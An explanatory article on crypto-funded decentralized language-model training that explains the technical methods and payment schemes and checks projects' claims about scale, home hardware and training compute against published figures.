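# Claims and measured results in crypto-funded decentralized AI training

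## How decentralized training works and who pays for it

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers that are in different places, belong to different owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. The largest AI companies instead put many thousands of chips in one or a few buildings and connect them with purpose-built networks. In recent years, a number of start-ups and online communities, several with roots in cryptocurrency, have trained language models the decentralized way. Nous Research, one of the better known of these groups, describes its network in *Democratizing AI* as "fault-tolerant and censorship-resistant" and promises that anyone will be able to take part.

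Decentralized training also matters to governments, because many proposals for regulating AI rest on compute governance, meaning rules that work through the chips and data centers a developer uses. The research institute Epoch AI points out in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that these proposals depend on internet training staying far behind frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. Thousands of scattered machines are harder to find than a few huge data centers.

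### Why training needs fast links

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each next token in a batch. The program calculates the loss, which measures how far off the predictions were. It then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows in which direction and how strongly a small change to that parameter would move the loss. An optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, adjusts all the parameters slightly, and the next step begins. After many steps the developers have a base model, which can continue a text but has not been tuned for chat or reasoning. Any such tuning is called post-training. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and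 they count the total arithmetic, or training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Confusingly, "token" is also the word for a unit of cryptocurrency. Text tokens and crypto tokens have nothing to do with each other.

No single chip can train a large model. According to *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company that builds a decentralized training network, GPT-4 needed over 10 terabytes of memory in training, while an H100, a standard Nvidia data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes. Engineers can split the model by placing different layers, or parts of layers, on different chips. They can also run several copies of the model side by side, each on its own share of the text (data parallelism). The copies have to combine their gradients before any of them can take the next training step, and each gradient has one number for every parameter in the model.

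Data-center networks are fast enough to handle the communication that training requires. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Internet connections offer hundreds of megabits per second. At eight bits to a byte, that is roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

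Epoch AI works out what that would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per parameter, sending one gradient and receiving the combined result means moving about 43 trillion bits, which takes around eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 updates (14.8 trillion text tokens in batches of 63 million), so at that speed it would last about 5,000 years. The estimate shows how much traffic practical methods have to eliminate, but it isn't an argument against decentralized training, because nobody trains over the internet this way.

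Decentralized training has to cope with machine failures as well as slow links. In the usual setup, one failed machine stops all the others. Avraham and colleagues report that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could restart each time because it owned the hardware. When training runs over the internet, the machines' owners can join or leave at any time. A 40-day run that Avraham and colleagues organized had 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Participants may also cheat by submitting junk, or by copying someone else's work and collecting the pay.

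### Four arrangements under one name

In the most common arrangement, each peer (one participant's machine or group of machines) holds a whole copy of the model. Each peer trains its copy alone for a while on its own share of the text, then exchanges pseudo-gradients with the other peers. A pseudo-gradient is the difference between a copy before and after that local training. Researchers at Google published this method in 2023 as DiLoCo, and found that peers could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used it with 100 steps between exchanges to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Covenant AI used a method derived from it to train Covenant-72B.

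Consilience, Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter model, fits this category only loosely. Its peers also hold whole copies of the model, but at every step they exchange a heavily compressed extract of their momentum, a running average of recent gradients. To hide the delay, each peer starts the next step while the results of the last one are still being sent.

Peers that hold a whole copy of the model need large machines. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) expected every peer to have at least eight B200s, a more recent Nvidia data-center chip. Eight B200s are not household equipment, so BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives the wrong impression of the hardware when it says that "anonymous miners on home internet connections" trained this model, whatever connections they used. Covenant AI claims that its run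 was permissionless, meaning open to anyone who met the technical conditions, whereas INTELLECT-1 and Consilience were whitelisted, with organizers approving the participants.

To train Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, Pluralis Research instead split the model's layers into seven consecutive stages and gave each worker one stage. A coordinating program sends a piece of text through one worker per stage, then works back through the same workers to compute the gradients. The weights of workers on the same stage diverge slightly, so the workers occasionally average a small part of them in the background. Because no worker has to hold the whole model, consumer graphics cards can take part, and they made up most of the 330 contributor nodes. Most of the traffic is intermediate results passing between stages, which Pluralis compresses about a hundredfold. Epoch AI explains that this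 traffic grows in proportion to a model's width, while computation grows with the square of the width, so workers spend a smaller share of their time waiting when the model is larger. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run still required certain nodes of Pluralis's own.

Teutonic runs a contest in which each participant downloads the current best checkpoint, the champion, trains it further in private on any hardware and data, and submits the result as a challenger. In each duel, a program compares the two models on the same 2,048-token stretches of text. The challenger becomes champion only if the lower bound of the confidence interval for its improvement in loss exceeds a set threshold. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the contest that produced the model Teutonic-I ran for 70 days in the summer of 2026, with 2,163 duels and 203 changes of champion.

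It is doubtful that this is decentralized training. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024), a white paper on an earlier contest of the same type, rightly distinguishes "decentralized training" from "decentralized competition". Contestants send only finished checkpoints and never merge their updates, so bandwidth is hardly a problem, and a good result doesn't show whether a joint training run can work over slow links. The rules would have allowed a winner to use an ordinary data center.

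In the last arrangement, distributed machines generate data for reinforcement learning but don't update the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The machines that write answers don't need to communicate with each other. They download the latest weights from time to time and upload text, and the method tolerates weights that are two to five steps out of date. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way. More than 800 nodes contributed, and the answer-writing network used four times as much compute as the nodes that did the training. This was post-training that started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, so most of INTELLECT-2's abilities came from that model. The next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, was trained in a centralized run.

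### How peers shrink what they send

Covenant-72B is a good example to work through, because Lidin and colleagues published the settings. One round of their method, SparseLoCo, goes as follows.

1. All peers start from identical weights. Each takes 30 optimizer steps on its own text, which fills about 20 minutes, and sends nothing. These are the local steps.
2. Each peer subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result is its pseudo-gradient, $\Delta$.
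3. It adds 95% of $e$, a store of leftovers from earlier rounds.
4. It cuts the sum into chunks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each chunk, counting size without regard to sign. This is sparsification.
5. It rounds each of the 64 to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. This is quantization.
6. Everything it did not send goes into the store of leftovers for next time. This is error feedback.
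7. Peers download each other's packets, average them and apply the average to the shared weights, so that all copies match again.

In symbols, with $Q$ for the rounding and $\hat\Delta$ for what a peer sends:

$$\hat\Delta = Q(\text{Top-}64(0.95\,e + \Delta)), \qquad e_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,e + \Delta - \hat\Delta$$

Error feedback makes it possible to drop so much. Suppose one parameter should move by 0.3 every round, but this is always too small for the top 64. Without a store, the parameter would never move. With it, the pending change grows from 0.3 to 0.585 to about 0.86, and keeps growing until it is large enough to enter the top 64. Small, persistent changes therefore arrive late, and with some loss because the store shrinks by 5% a round.

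A full chunk has 4,096 values of 32 bits each, or 131,072 bits. Compression keeps 64 values of 2 bits each, and each needs another 12 bits to record which of the 4,096 positions it came from. The compressed chunk is therefore 64 × 14 = 896 bits, most of which record positions. This is a little over 146 times smaller than the full chunk, matching the compression ratio that Lidin and colleagues give. Local steps reduce traffic further, because peers exchange data only once every 30 steps. Together, the two methods make the traffic per peer about 4,400 times smaller than if everyone sent full gradients at every step. These figures don't measure how much quality the model loses.

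Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, which left the chips busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, used 8-bit numbers and no sparsification, and its peers spent about 8 minutes synchronizing after every 38 minutes of work.

The 70 seconds doesn't match the bandwidth that Lidin and colleagues assume, which is at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up for each node. With the settings above, a packet for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take more than two minutes, and downloading the packets of 19 other peers at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The published time would be more plausible if the limit applied to each of a peer's eight chips, giving the whole peer about 4 gigabits per second. This is only a guess, but it is a reason for caution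 about describing these links as household broadband.

### How a crypto token can pay for training

Earlier projects of this type, such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins on other people's computers, asked participants to donate computing time. Crypto projects want to pay participants for it. Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, quotes Karan Malhotra, a co-founder of Nous Research, on getting people to offer idle chips "less as a donation but more as a transaction".

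Bittensor shows how this can work. It is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central bookkeeper, and it has its own currency, TAO. The network divides into subnets, each with one AI task. Miners do the task, and validators score what the miners submit. The protocol then creates new TAO, known as emissions, and distributes it according to the scores. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, gives the split within a subnet as 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. (Maymin is a business-school academic who also co-owns a project on Bittensor.)

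As of March 2026, the protocol issued half a TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day. At a price of about $345, that came to about $1.2 million a day for 128 subnets. The average was about $9,700 per subnet, of which the miners shared $4,000, but emissions differed by a factor of 77 between subnets.

Investors' money determines a subnet's share of emissions. Each subnet has its own crypto token, which people buy by depositing TAO in an automated pool. The pool keeps the product of its two reserves constant, so every purchase raises the price. For example, if a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, the price is 0.1 TAO. A deposit of 10 TAO, or 1% of the pool's TAO, leaves about 9,901 subnet tokens and raises the price by about 2%, to 0.102 TAO. Since November 2025, the protocol has allotted emissions according to recent net deposits, so a subnet that attracts buyers has more to pay its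 miners. Maymin describes this as a feedback loop.

Bittensor can fund training without a customer for the model. The cost falls on TAO holders, whose share of the total supply shrinks as new coins are issued, and on the people who buy the coins miners sell. Macrocosmos says that building on Bittensor allows it to "subsidize that training cost". A subsidy may be a good way to fund research, but it makes a run's budget depend on the market and on how many coins are issued. In December 2025, a scheduled halving cut emissions from 1 TAO per block to 0.5, but it did not reduce miners' electricity bills. A subsidized run also doesn't prove that decentralized training is cheap. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an academic survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), finds that the industry has mostly demonstrated feasibility and has yet to provide rigorous cost comparisons with centralized systems.

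Projects pay participants in different ways. For Covenant-72B, a validator estimated how much each peer's packet lowered the loss on small samples of text and rewarded peers accordingly. The contest that Macrocosmos described was close to winner-takes-all, with about 96% of the reward weight going to the best model. Pluralis proposes that no participant ever hold the full model weights, so that nobody can take the model and its future earnings could stay with the people who trained it.

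### The projects and their money

Covenant AI ran Bittensor's Subnet 3 under the name Templar and trained Covenant-72B there, then left some time before late April 2026. According to *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*, an article on the Bittensor community site TAO Daily, a developer known as Const rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic four days after Covenant AI left. The operator and training method changed, but miners are still paid in TAO emissions.

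Venture capital funds Nous Research. In April 2025 it raised $50 million, almost all of it from Paradigm, a large crypto fund that confirmed the amount to Schwartz. Nous planned to spend much of the money on computing power. It had previously raised around $20 million in seed rounds. The Paradigm round assigned a value of $1 billion to a crypto token that did not yet exist. Nous had not decided whether to pay contributors in its own coin or in that of Solana, the blockchain that coordinates its training network, Psyche. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Consilience as a run on a testnet, a trial version of a blockchain on which coins normally have no market value. About fifteen months after the Paradigm round, The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* relayed a TechCrunch report, based on unnamed sources, of talks over a further round led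 by Robot Ventures.

The funding of the other five companies is unconfirmed, so calling any of them crypto-funded would first require that company's own announcement of its investors.

| Project | Known for | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor subnet 3 as Templar (Covenant AI) | Covenant-72B, whole copies | Token emissions (TAO) |
| Bittensor subnet 3 as Teutonic | Teutonic-I, contest | Token emissions (TAO) |
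| Nous Research (Psyche) | Consilience 40B, whole copies | Crypto venture funds, chiefly Paradigm |
| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-1, whole copies; INTELLECT-2, practice answers | Unconfirmed |
| Pluralis Research | Pluralis-8B, model in slices | Unconfirmed |
| Gensyn | Network for training on scattered devices | Unconfirmed |
| Sentient | Open-source AI network | Unconfirmed |
| 0G Labs | Blockchain for AI applications | Unconfirmed |

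## Turn the claim into something that can be checked

Claims about decentralized training come from three groups. Researchers write technical papers, which other researchers can check. Founders post on blogs and in chat groups, partly to recruit participants. Promoters, including investors, community news sites and companies that sell blockchain services, repeat the claims to a wider public. Claims often get stronger as people repeat them, so it helps to find the earliest version and its date. Most claims also leave out something a reader would need to test them.

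| Claim | Model and date | Comparison | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open AGI" | A published model, and a date by which it should qualify | A threshold for AGI, fixed in advance | Scores on the tests that the threshold names |
| Frontier scale or parity | A named checkpoint, on its release date | The best models available on that date | Training compute for scale, benchmark scores for parity |
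| Largest run ever | A finished run, with its end date | Other runs of the same type | Training compute, not parameters alone |
| Idle or home hardware | A named run, from start to finish | Equipment that households own, or that would otherwise stand unused | Number, type and location of each participant's chips |
| Censorship resistance | A named run and the software it used | A particular opponent, such as a court, a cloud company or the project's own operator | Whether training continued after that opponent tried to stop it |

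### Phrases without a threshold

Sentient and others say they want to build "open AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. People disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify, so a project could use a loose definition to declare success with an existing model, or a strict one to go decades without its claim being shown false.

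"Open" is just as vague. It can mean that anyone may download the weights, that the developers have published the training data, or that anyone may take part in the training. Anyone can download INTELLECT-1, but Prime Intellect chose who trained it. "Open AGI" would become testable if a project promised to publish, by a certain date, a model with a certain score on a certain test.

Claims of censorship resistance have a similar problem because they rarely specify who the censor would be. Nous Research applies the term to its whole network. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* describes a run with "no single owner, and no gatekeeping". Gatekeeping concerns who may join a run. A run open to everyone could still lack censorship resistance if it depended on one company's servers, because that company could stop it.

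### From "competitive" to "frontier scale"

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as "competitive with centralized models trained at a similar scale". They compare it mainly with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. They add that the comparisons are not fully controlled, since the models differ in data, tokenizers and training recipes. They also call the run the largest collaborative pre-training run over the internet in both compute and model size, a category that excludes everything the large laboratories have trained in their own data centers.

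TAO Daily called the same model "the largest frontier-scale model ever trained" in a permissionless setting and concluded that decentralized AI at frontier scale "is no longer theoretical". In the same article, it put the model's abilities at "roughly Llama-2-70B-era performance". These statements are compatible only if "frontier-scale" means a parameter count that was impressive in 2023. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, wrote in April 2026 that the model was "competitive with billion-dollar lab outputs". It named Llama 2 70B as the comparison but didn't mention that model's age.

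The founders were more careful than their promoters on this point. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF* recounts a conversation between Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, and Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor who goes by Const. Steeves conceded that a 70-billion-parameter model might not rival the latest frontier systems, but argued that training one over the internet with incentives was a first. The article is a poor source for numbers. It gives the training data as 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the 1.1 trillion in the paper.

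"Largest" is hard to settle because several projects can claim it. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that Jon Durbin of Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, demonstrated decentralized training of a 176-billion-parameter model across four internet-connected nodes. That model has more than twice as many parameters as Covenant-72B. But developers choose the number of parameters before training begins, and they could train a huge model only briefly. A demonstration counts as a competing claim once its developers show how much text the model trained on and publish the result.

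### What the famous supporters said

On the All-In podcast in March 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the training run on subnet 3. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Calls Bittensor Modern ‘Folding@Home’* (Gill, 2026) quotes both men. Palihapitiya described "a 4 billion parameter llama model", which is one-eighteenth the size of Covenant-72B. Even a member of the Bittensor community, Zacharia, made fun of the mistake in *Chaos, correction, and Jensen*. Huang replied to Palihapitiya that the run was "a modern version of folding@home". The price of TAO passed $300 for the first time since November.

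0G Labs' *DiLoCoX* (2026), a post by a company that builds a blockchain for AI applications, turned the remark into a stronger claim, reporting that Huang had said "decentralized AI training works". Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* (2026), an article on a small independent site, objects that he offered an analogy, not an endorsement. That reading fits the quotation better. Huang's comparison to Folding@home, a project in which people pool their computers, is about how the participants organized the work. It isn't evidence of the model's quality, especially since the person who described the model to him got its size wrong.

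Promoters also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI. On 13 March 2026, BlockEden.xyz reported that Clark had "called out the achievement". His discussion of the finished model, Covenant-72B, appeared three days later in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026). He calls the run "a meaningful win" for distributed training and says the technology is important to track. He also says that people would have enjoyed the model in 2023 or 2024, and that the state of the art in decentralized training is "a long way from the frontier" because companies train modern frontier models on tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. He estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160.

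### Home connections and data-center chips

Noda (2026), a software engineer writing on BlockEden.xyz's blog, gives the boldest version of the home-hardware claim. In her account, 70 independent contributors trained Covenant-72B with "commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections" and "without a single data center". (GPUs are graphics chips, the type of processor that does most AI training.)

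Lidin and colleagues report at least 70 participants, but that is the number of different blockchain identities over the whole run. They capped each round at 20 contributors, and the average was 16.9. Each peer was expected to provide at least eight B200s, so a full round used about 160 data-center chips and an average round about 135. Some peers provided more than eight. An average of 24.4 peers were active at a time, including some whose submissions the validator left out of the model, so roughly 195 chips were probably running.

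Own Your Mind puts the street price of a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000, so a single peer's eight chips would cost $240,000 to $320,000. Participants could have rented instead, but a server with eight B200s available to rent would almost certainly be in a data center. It's also hard to call hardware idle if participants bought or rented it to earn TAO.

Covenant AI disclosed the hardware requirement in *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run. The company writes that "anyone in the world can participate freely", and in the next sentence that participants need at least eight B200s or the equivalent to be competitive. These statements can both be true, since nobody had to ask for permission but very few people own such a machine.

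The confusion seems to come from the word "commodity". Lidin and colleagues use it for the internet links between peers. Noda uses it for the chips as well, while Own Your Mind rightly distinguishes commodity internet from commodity hardware. Even for the links, the published transfer times are hard to reconcile with an ordinary household connection.

The founders planned to use home hardware later. At the launch conversation, they described a successor method that would combine different types of chips and group smaller machines into clusters. According to TAO Daily, Steeves said the network could draw on home mining rigs and gaming PCs if this method became viable. The home-hardware claim is much more accurate for Pluralis-8B, because most of its contributor nodes were consumer graphics cards, but that model is far smaller than Covenant-72B.

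### The one-trillion-parameter model

In April 2026, after Covenant AI had left subnet 3, Steeves rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic and set out his ambitions on Discord. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), he wrote that Teutonic would train a convincing 1-billion-parameter model in a week, when Covenant AI had needed three months, and a 30-billion-parameter model in a month instead of a year. He also wrote, "We are going to train 1 Trillion," and said Covenant AI had taken the whole life of the subnet to reach 72 billion.

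The first two targets have durations, but the third has no date. TAO Daily called the trillion parameters a long-term target and laid out a path from roughly 1 billion to 10 billion, 100 billion and then 1 trillion. Steeves told the community that the 1-billion-parameter stage was only a test.

On 22 April, BlockEden.xyz turned this into a public commitment to a run in "mid-to-late May 2026". It warned that peers would have to synchronize 14 times as much data per step as for Covenant-72B, which would be a serious obstacle to joint training. The warning doesn't apply to Teutonic, because the subnet had already abandoned joint training and Teutonic's contestants never exchange gradients.

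Steeves also announced a 24-billion-parameter looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times. TAO Daily presented it as a step between the 10-billion and 100-billion targets. TAO Daily's *Bittensor This Week* later reported that subnet 3 was training models with an architecture called Quasar, "starting with a 10B model".

The contest that produced Teutonic-I ran from 2 June to 10 August. Dendrite Holdings says the model has 8,602,037,248 parameters and is "marketed as 10B", which is 16% above the actual count. One trillion parameters is about 116 times the actual count. Subnet 3 does not appear to have finished a larger model after that, as of early October 2026.

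How badly this reflects on Steeves depends on which version of the promise one checks. BlockEden.xyz's version had a date, and nothing like it happened in May. Steeves's own target of 30 billion parameters in a month also looks far too optimistic, since the summer contest took 70 days to produce a model less than a third that size. He gave no date for reaching a trillion parameters, so he could still meet that target.

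### 0G Labs' 107-billion-parameter model

0G Labs claims to have trained a larger model than Covenant-72B, and to have done so earlier. In *Beyond Centralized Limits*, the company announced "the First Globally Distributed 100B+ Parameter AI Model" and claimed that its method, DiLoCoX, "proves that frontier-scale model development no longer requires centralized superclusters". The announcement refers to a technical paper, so the claim is easy to check.

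In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at China Mobile and 0G Labs split a model into stages and let groups of chips train separately for a while before exchanging compressed pseudo-gradients. To save time, the chips keep training during each exchange. For the largest experiment, the researchers took the design of an existing model, Qwen1.5, and removed two of its 80 layers. They trained the resulting 107-billion-parameter model on 160 Nvidia A800 data-center chips, in 20 machines with eight chips each.

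Qi and colleagues simulated a slow network by using a Linux tool to limit traffic between workers to 1 gigabit per second. This is a reasonable way to test compression, but it doesn't reproduce machines that drop out or participants who cheat. The paper describes no outside participants and no machines spread around the world, so it doesn't support the phrase "globally distributed".

The training was also very short, at 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. The final loss was 4.20, which means the model was about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 67 equally likely ones. Ordinary training without compression reached 3.90, or about 49 equally likely tokens. Qi and colleagues report no benchmark scores. When the paper came out, Clark (2025) pointed out in *Import AI 418* that they hadn't disclosed the number of training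 tokens either. He concluded that they had "substantially de-risked" training at this scale but hadn't strictly trained a full model of more than 100 billion parameters.

The most quoted result is a 357-fold speedup. DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens per second, against 10.4 for AllReduce, the standard procedure in which chips combine their full gradients at every step. However, both ran over a network limited to 1 gigabit per second, which is slower than any data center would choose. Qi and colleagues are therefore wrong when they write in their conclusion that the method is 357 times faster "compared with a centralized cluster".

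The measured speed was also far from what a full training run would need. At 3,728 tokens per second, training on the 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B would take more than nine years. Newer chips, or more of them, would shorten that, but someone would have to show that the method still works with them.

0G Labs later conceded most of this. Its March 2026 post calls the experiment "a proof-of-concept run, not production-scale training", acknowledges that the bandwidth was simulated, and says that the weights are not available and that the company is retraining the model with open participation. But the same post opens by claiming that 0G trained a 107-billion-parameter model "on standard 1 Gbps network connections" before Bittensor's success. CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) omits the caveats, describes the simulated link as "standard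 1 Gbps internet", and calls the experiment "the largest decentralized AI model on record".

In May, 0G Labs (2026) presented a different model, with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. People can download and test this model, but it isn't evidence for the earlier claim about 107 billion parameters.

### Goals and results

The projects' best defense is that they were stating goals. In The Defiant's *0G Labs Achieves Breakthrough in Decentralized AI Training With 100 Billion+ Parameters*, 0G Labs chief executive Michael Heinrich called DiLoCoX "both a proof of concept and a statement of intent". Research needs ambitious goals, and a founder who misses one has not necessarily misled anyone. Steeves wrote about what Teutonic was going to do, and Covenant AI wrote about the "goal of producing models competitive with centralized labs", so it would be unfair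 to quote either as claiming success.

The defense works only for statements about the future. 0G Labs wrote that it had trained a model and that this proved something about frontier-scale development, and Noda described home connections in a run that was already over. Both were describing results, and good intentions don't make those descriptions accurate. A goal needs a date and a measurement before anyone can hold its author to it. Without them, readers should give it no weight as evidence of what decentralized training can do today.

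On Bittensor, emissions follow recent deposits, so a project can attract money with a promise before it has trained anything. In April, at least, Steeves did not try to exploit this. Dare still held the owner key to subnet 3, and Steeves asked people on Discord not to buy the subnet's token until that was resolved.

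## Calculate how much training was done

A run's training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

In the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When a token passes forward through the model, the chip performs two operations for each parameter: it multiplies the parameter by a value and adds the result to a sum. The backward pass takes about four more, because the chip has to calculate how the loss depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights.

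INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in its text, but including it would add only about 2% for Covenant-72B. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, *N* is the number of active parameters.

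| Model | Type of run | Parameters | Text tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Decentralized | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.08 × 10²² (measured) |
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralized | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B, published checkpoint | Decentralized | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralized | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
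| K2 | Centralized | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centralized | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | Centralized | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | Centralized | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Lidin and colleagues list the token counts for the five models from INTELLECT-1 to LLaMA-2-70B. Avraham and colleagues measured the compute used to train Pluralis-8B. The formula doesn't give a single answer for that model, because its compressed design has 8.6 billion trainable parameters but represents an uncompressed model of about 12 billion. The formula gives 2.6 × 10²² FLOP with the smaller parameter count and 3.6 × 10²² FLOP with the larger, and the measured value lies between them.

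The last two rows are rough outside estimates. Epoch AI describes GPT-4 as similar in scale to a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It also finds that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 is consistent with that ratio.

Covenant-72B therefore used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute and a fortieth of GPT-4's. It used a little over half as much as LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023. There appear to be no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. If frontier compute has kept growing, the gap is now more than a thousandfold.

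Dendrite Holdings doesn't appear to have published a token count for Teutonic-I, so its compute can't be calculated with the formula. Even a token count for the winning line of checkpoints would leave out the training done on losing challengers. With 8.6 billion parameters, Teutonic-I would have needed about 9.3 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute. Over a 70-day contest, that would be about 1.5 million tokens per second, nine times the steady speed of the Pluralis-8B run.

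### How exact the token count is

Covenant AI says in its early progress report that its token counts are estimates. Peers send pseudo-gradients but don't report how much text they processed, and a peer with faster code or better chips can process more in the same time. The company multiplies the number of active peers by the expected batch size, the number of local steps and the length of each text, then corrects for failed uploads. If it notices that peers have become faster, it gives them less time per round, which makes the estimate more accurate.

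Templar Research's model card, *Covenant72B*, lists a target of 1.2 trillion tokens, and TAO Daily reported about that many when the training ended. The paper's figure of 1.1 trillion is better because it comes from the people who ran the training and includes the final phase. The 9% difference is negligible next to a thousandfold gap.

The total also depends on whether to count work the validator left out, which on average came from about three in ten active peers. If those peers trained as instructed, the network used about 44% more compute than went into the model. The table counts only training that reached the model, which is a fairer basis for comparison with a centralized run.

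### Whether Covenant-72B was the largest run

Lidin and colleagues claim the record for both parameters and compute. However, Epoch AI wrote in December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, that the largest decentralized runs ranged from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The upper end is higher than Covenant-72B's total.

Epoch AI names three models: INTELLECT-1, an earlier 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis, and Consilience. Only Consilience is large enough to explain Epoch AI's upper figure, and it would have needed about 2.5 trillion tokens, twice as many as its published checkpoint received. It could have received that many, since Lidin and colleagues describe the run as ongoing and the checkpoint they tested came from its first stage. Consilience would overtake Covenant-72B in training compute at about 2 trillion tokens. But Epoch AI doesn't give a token count for its upper figure,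 which may just be rounded up generously.

Based on published token counts, Covenant-72B had used more compute than any other decentralized run when it finished, about 1.7 times as much as Consilience. BlockEden.xyz calls it the largest completed run "by a wide margin". This is fair if Consilience doesn't count as completed, because Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

Other companies claim the record based on parameter count. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) called its 107-billion-parameter model 48% larger than Covenant-72B. Without a token count, nobody can calculate that model's compute exactly. But even a hundred passes over its small Wikipedia dataset, which would have taken about a month at the published speed, would have used less than a fiftieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

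Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos makes a similar claim in *Orion-100B*, which describes the training of a 100-billion-parameter model as, to his knowledge, "the largest distributed LLM pretraining run conducted over the open internet". Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages and ran three copies on 48 rented A100s, an older Nvidia data-center chip, in five American data centers. It stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The formula gives 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much compute. At Orion's average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, matching that compute would take almost three years.

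TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* compares parameters and hourly costs, and declares that Orion beat Covenant-72B "across every meaningful dimension". Cruz much more cautiously calls the experiment a demonstration that the system works, "not a complete model training run". The experiment is useful as a test of splitting a very large model across slow links.

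Macrocosmos spent far more compute on its preparations. Cruz reports more than 700 experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on almost 15 trillion tokens in total. That comes to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 200 times as much as Orion and more than a quarter of Covenant-72B's total. This compute doesn't count towards the record because no single model received all that training.

As of early October 2026, no decentralized run known to be larger than Covenant-72B appears to have finished. Pluralis-8B, which trained in May and June, used about a sixteenth as much compute. Subnet 3's next model, Teutonic-II, has about 110 billion parameters, of which roughly 7.3 billion are active for each token. Its weights were still random in August, according to *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, user greyAll's copy of the model card. Because so few of its parameters are active, Teutonic-II would need about 11 trillion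 tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute.

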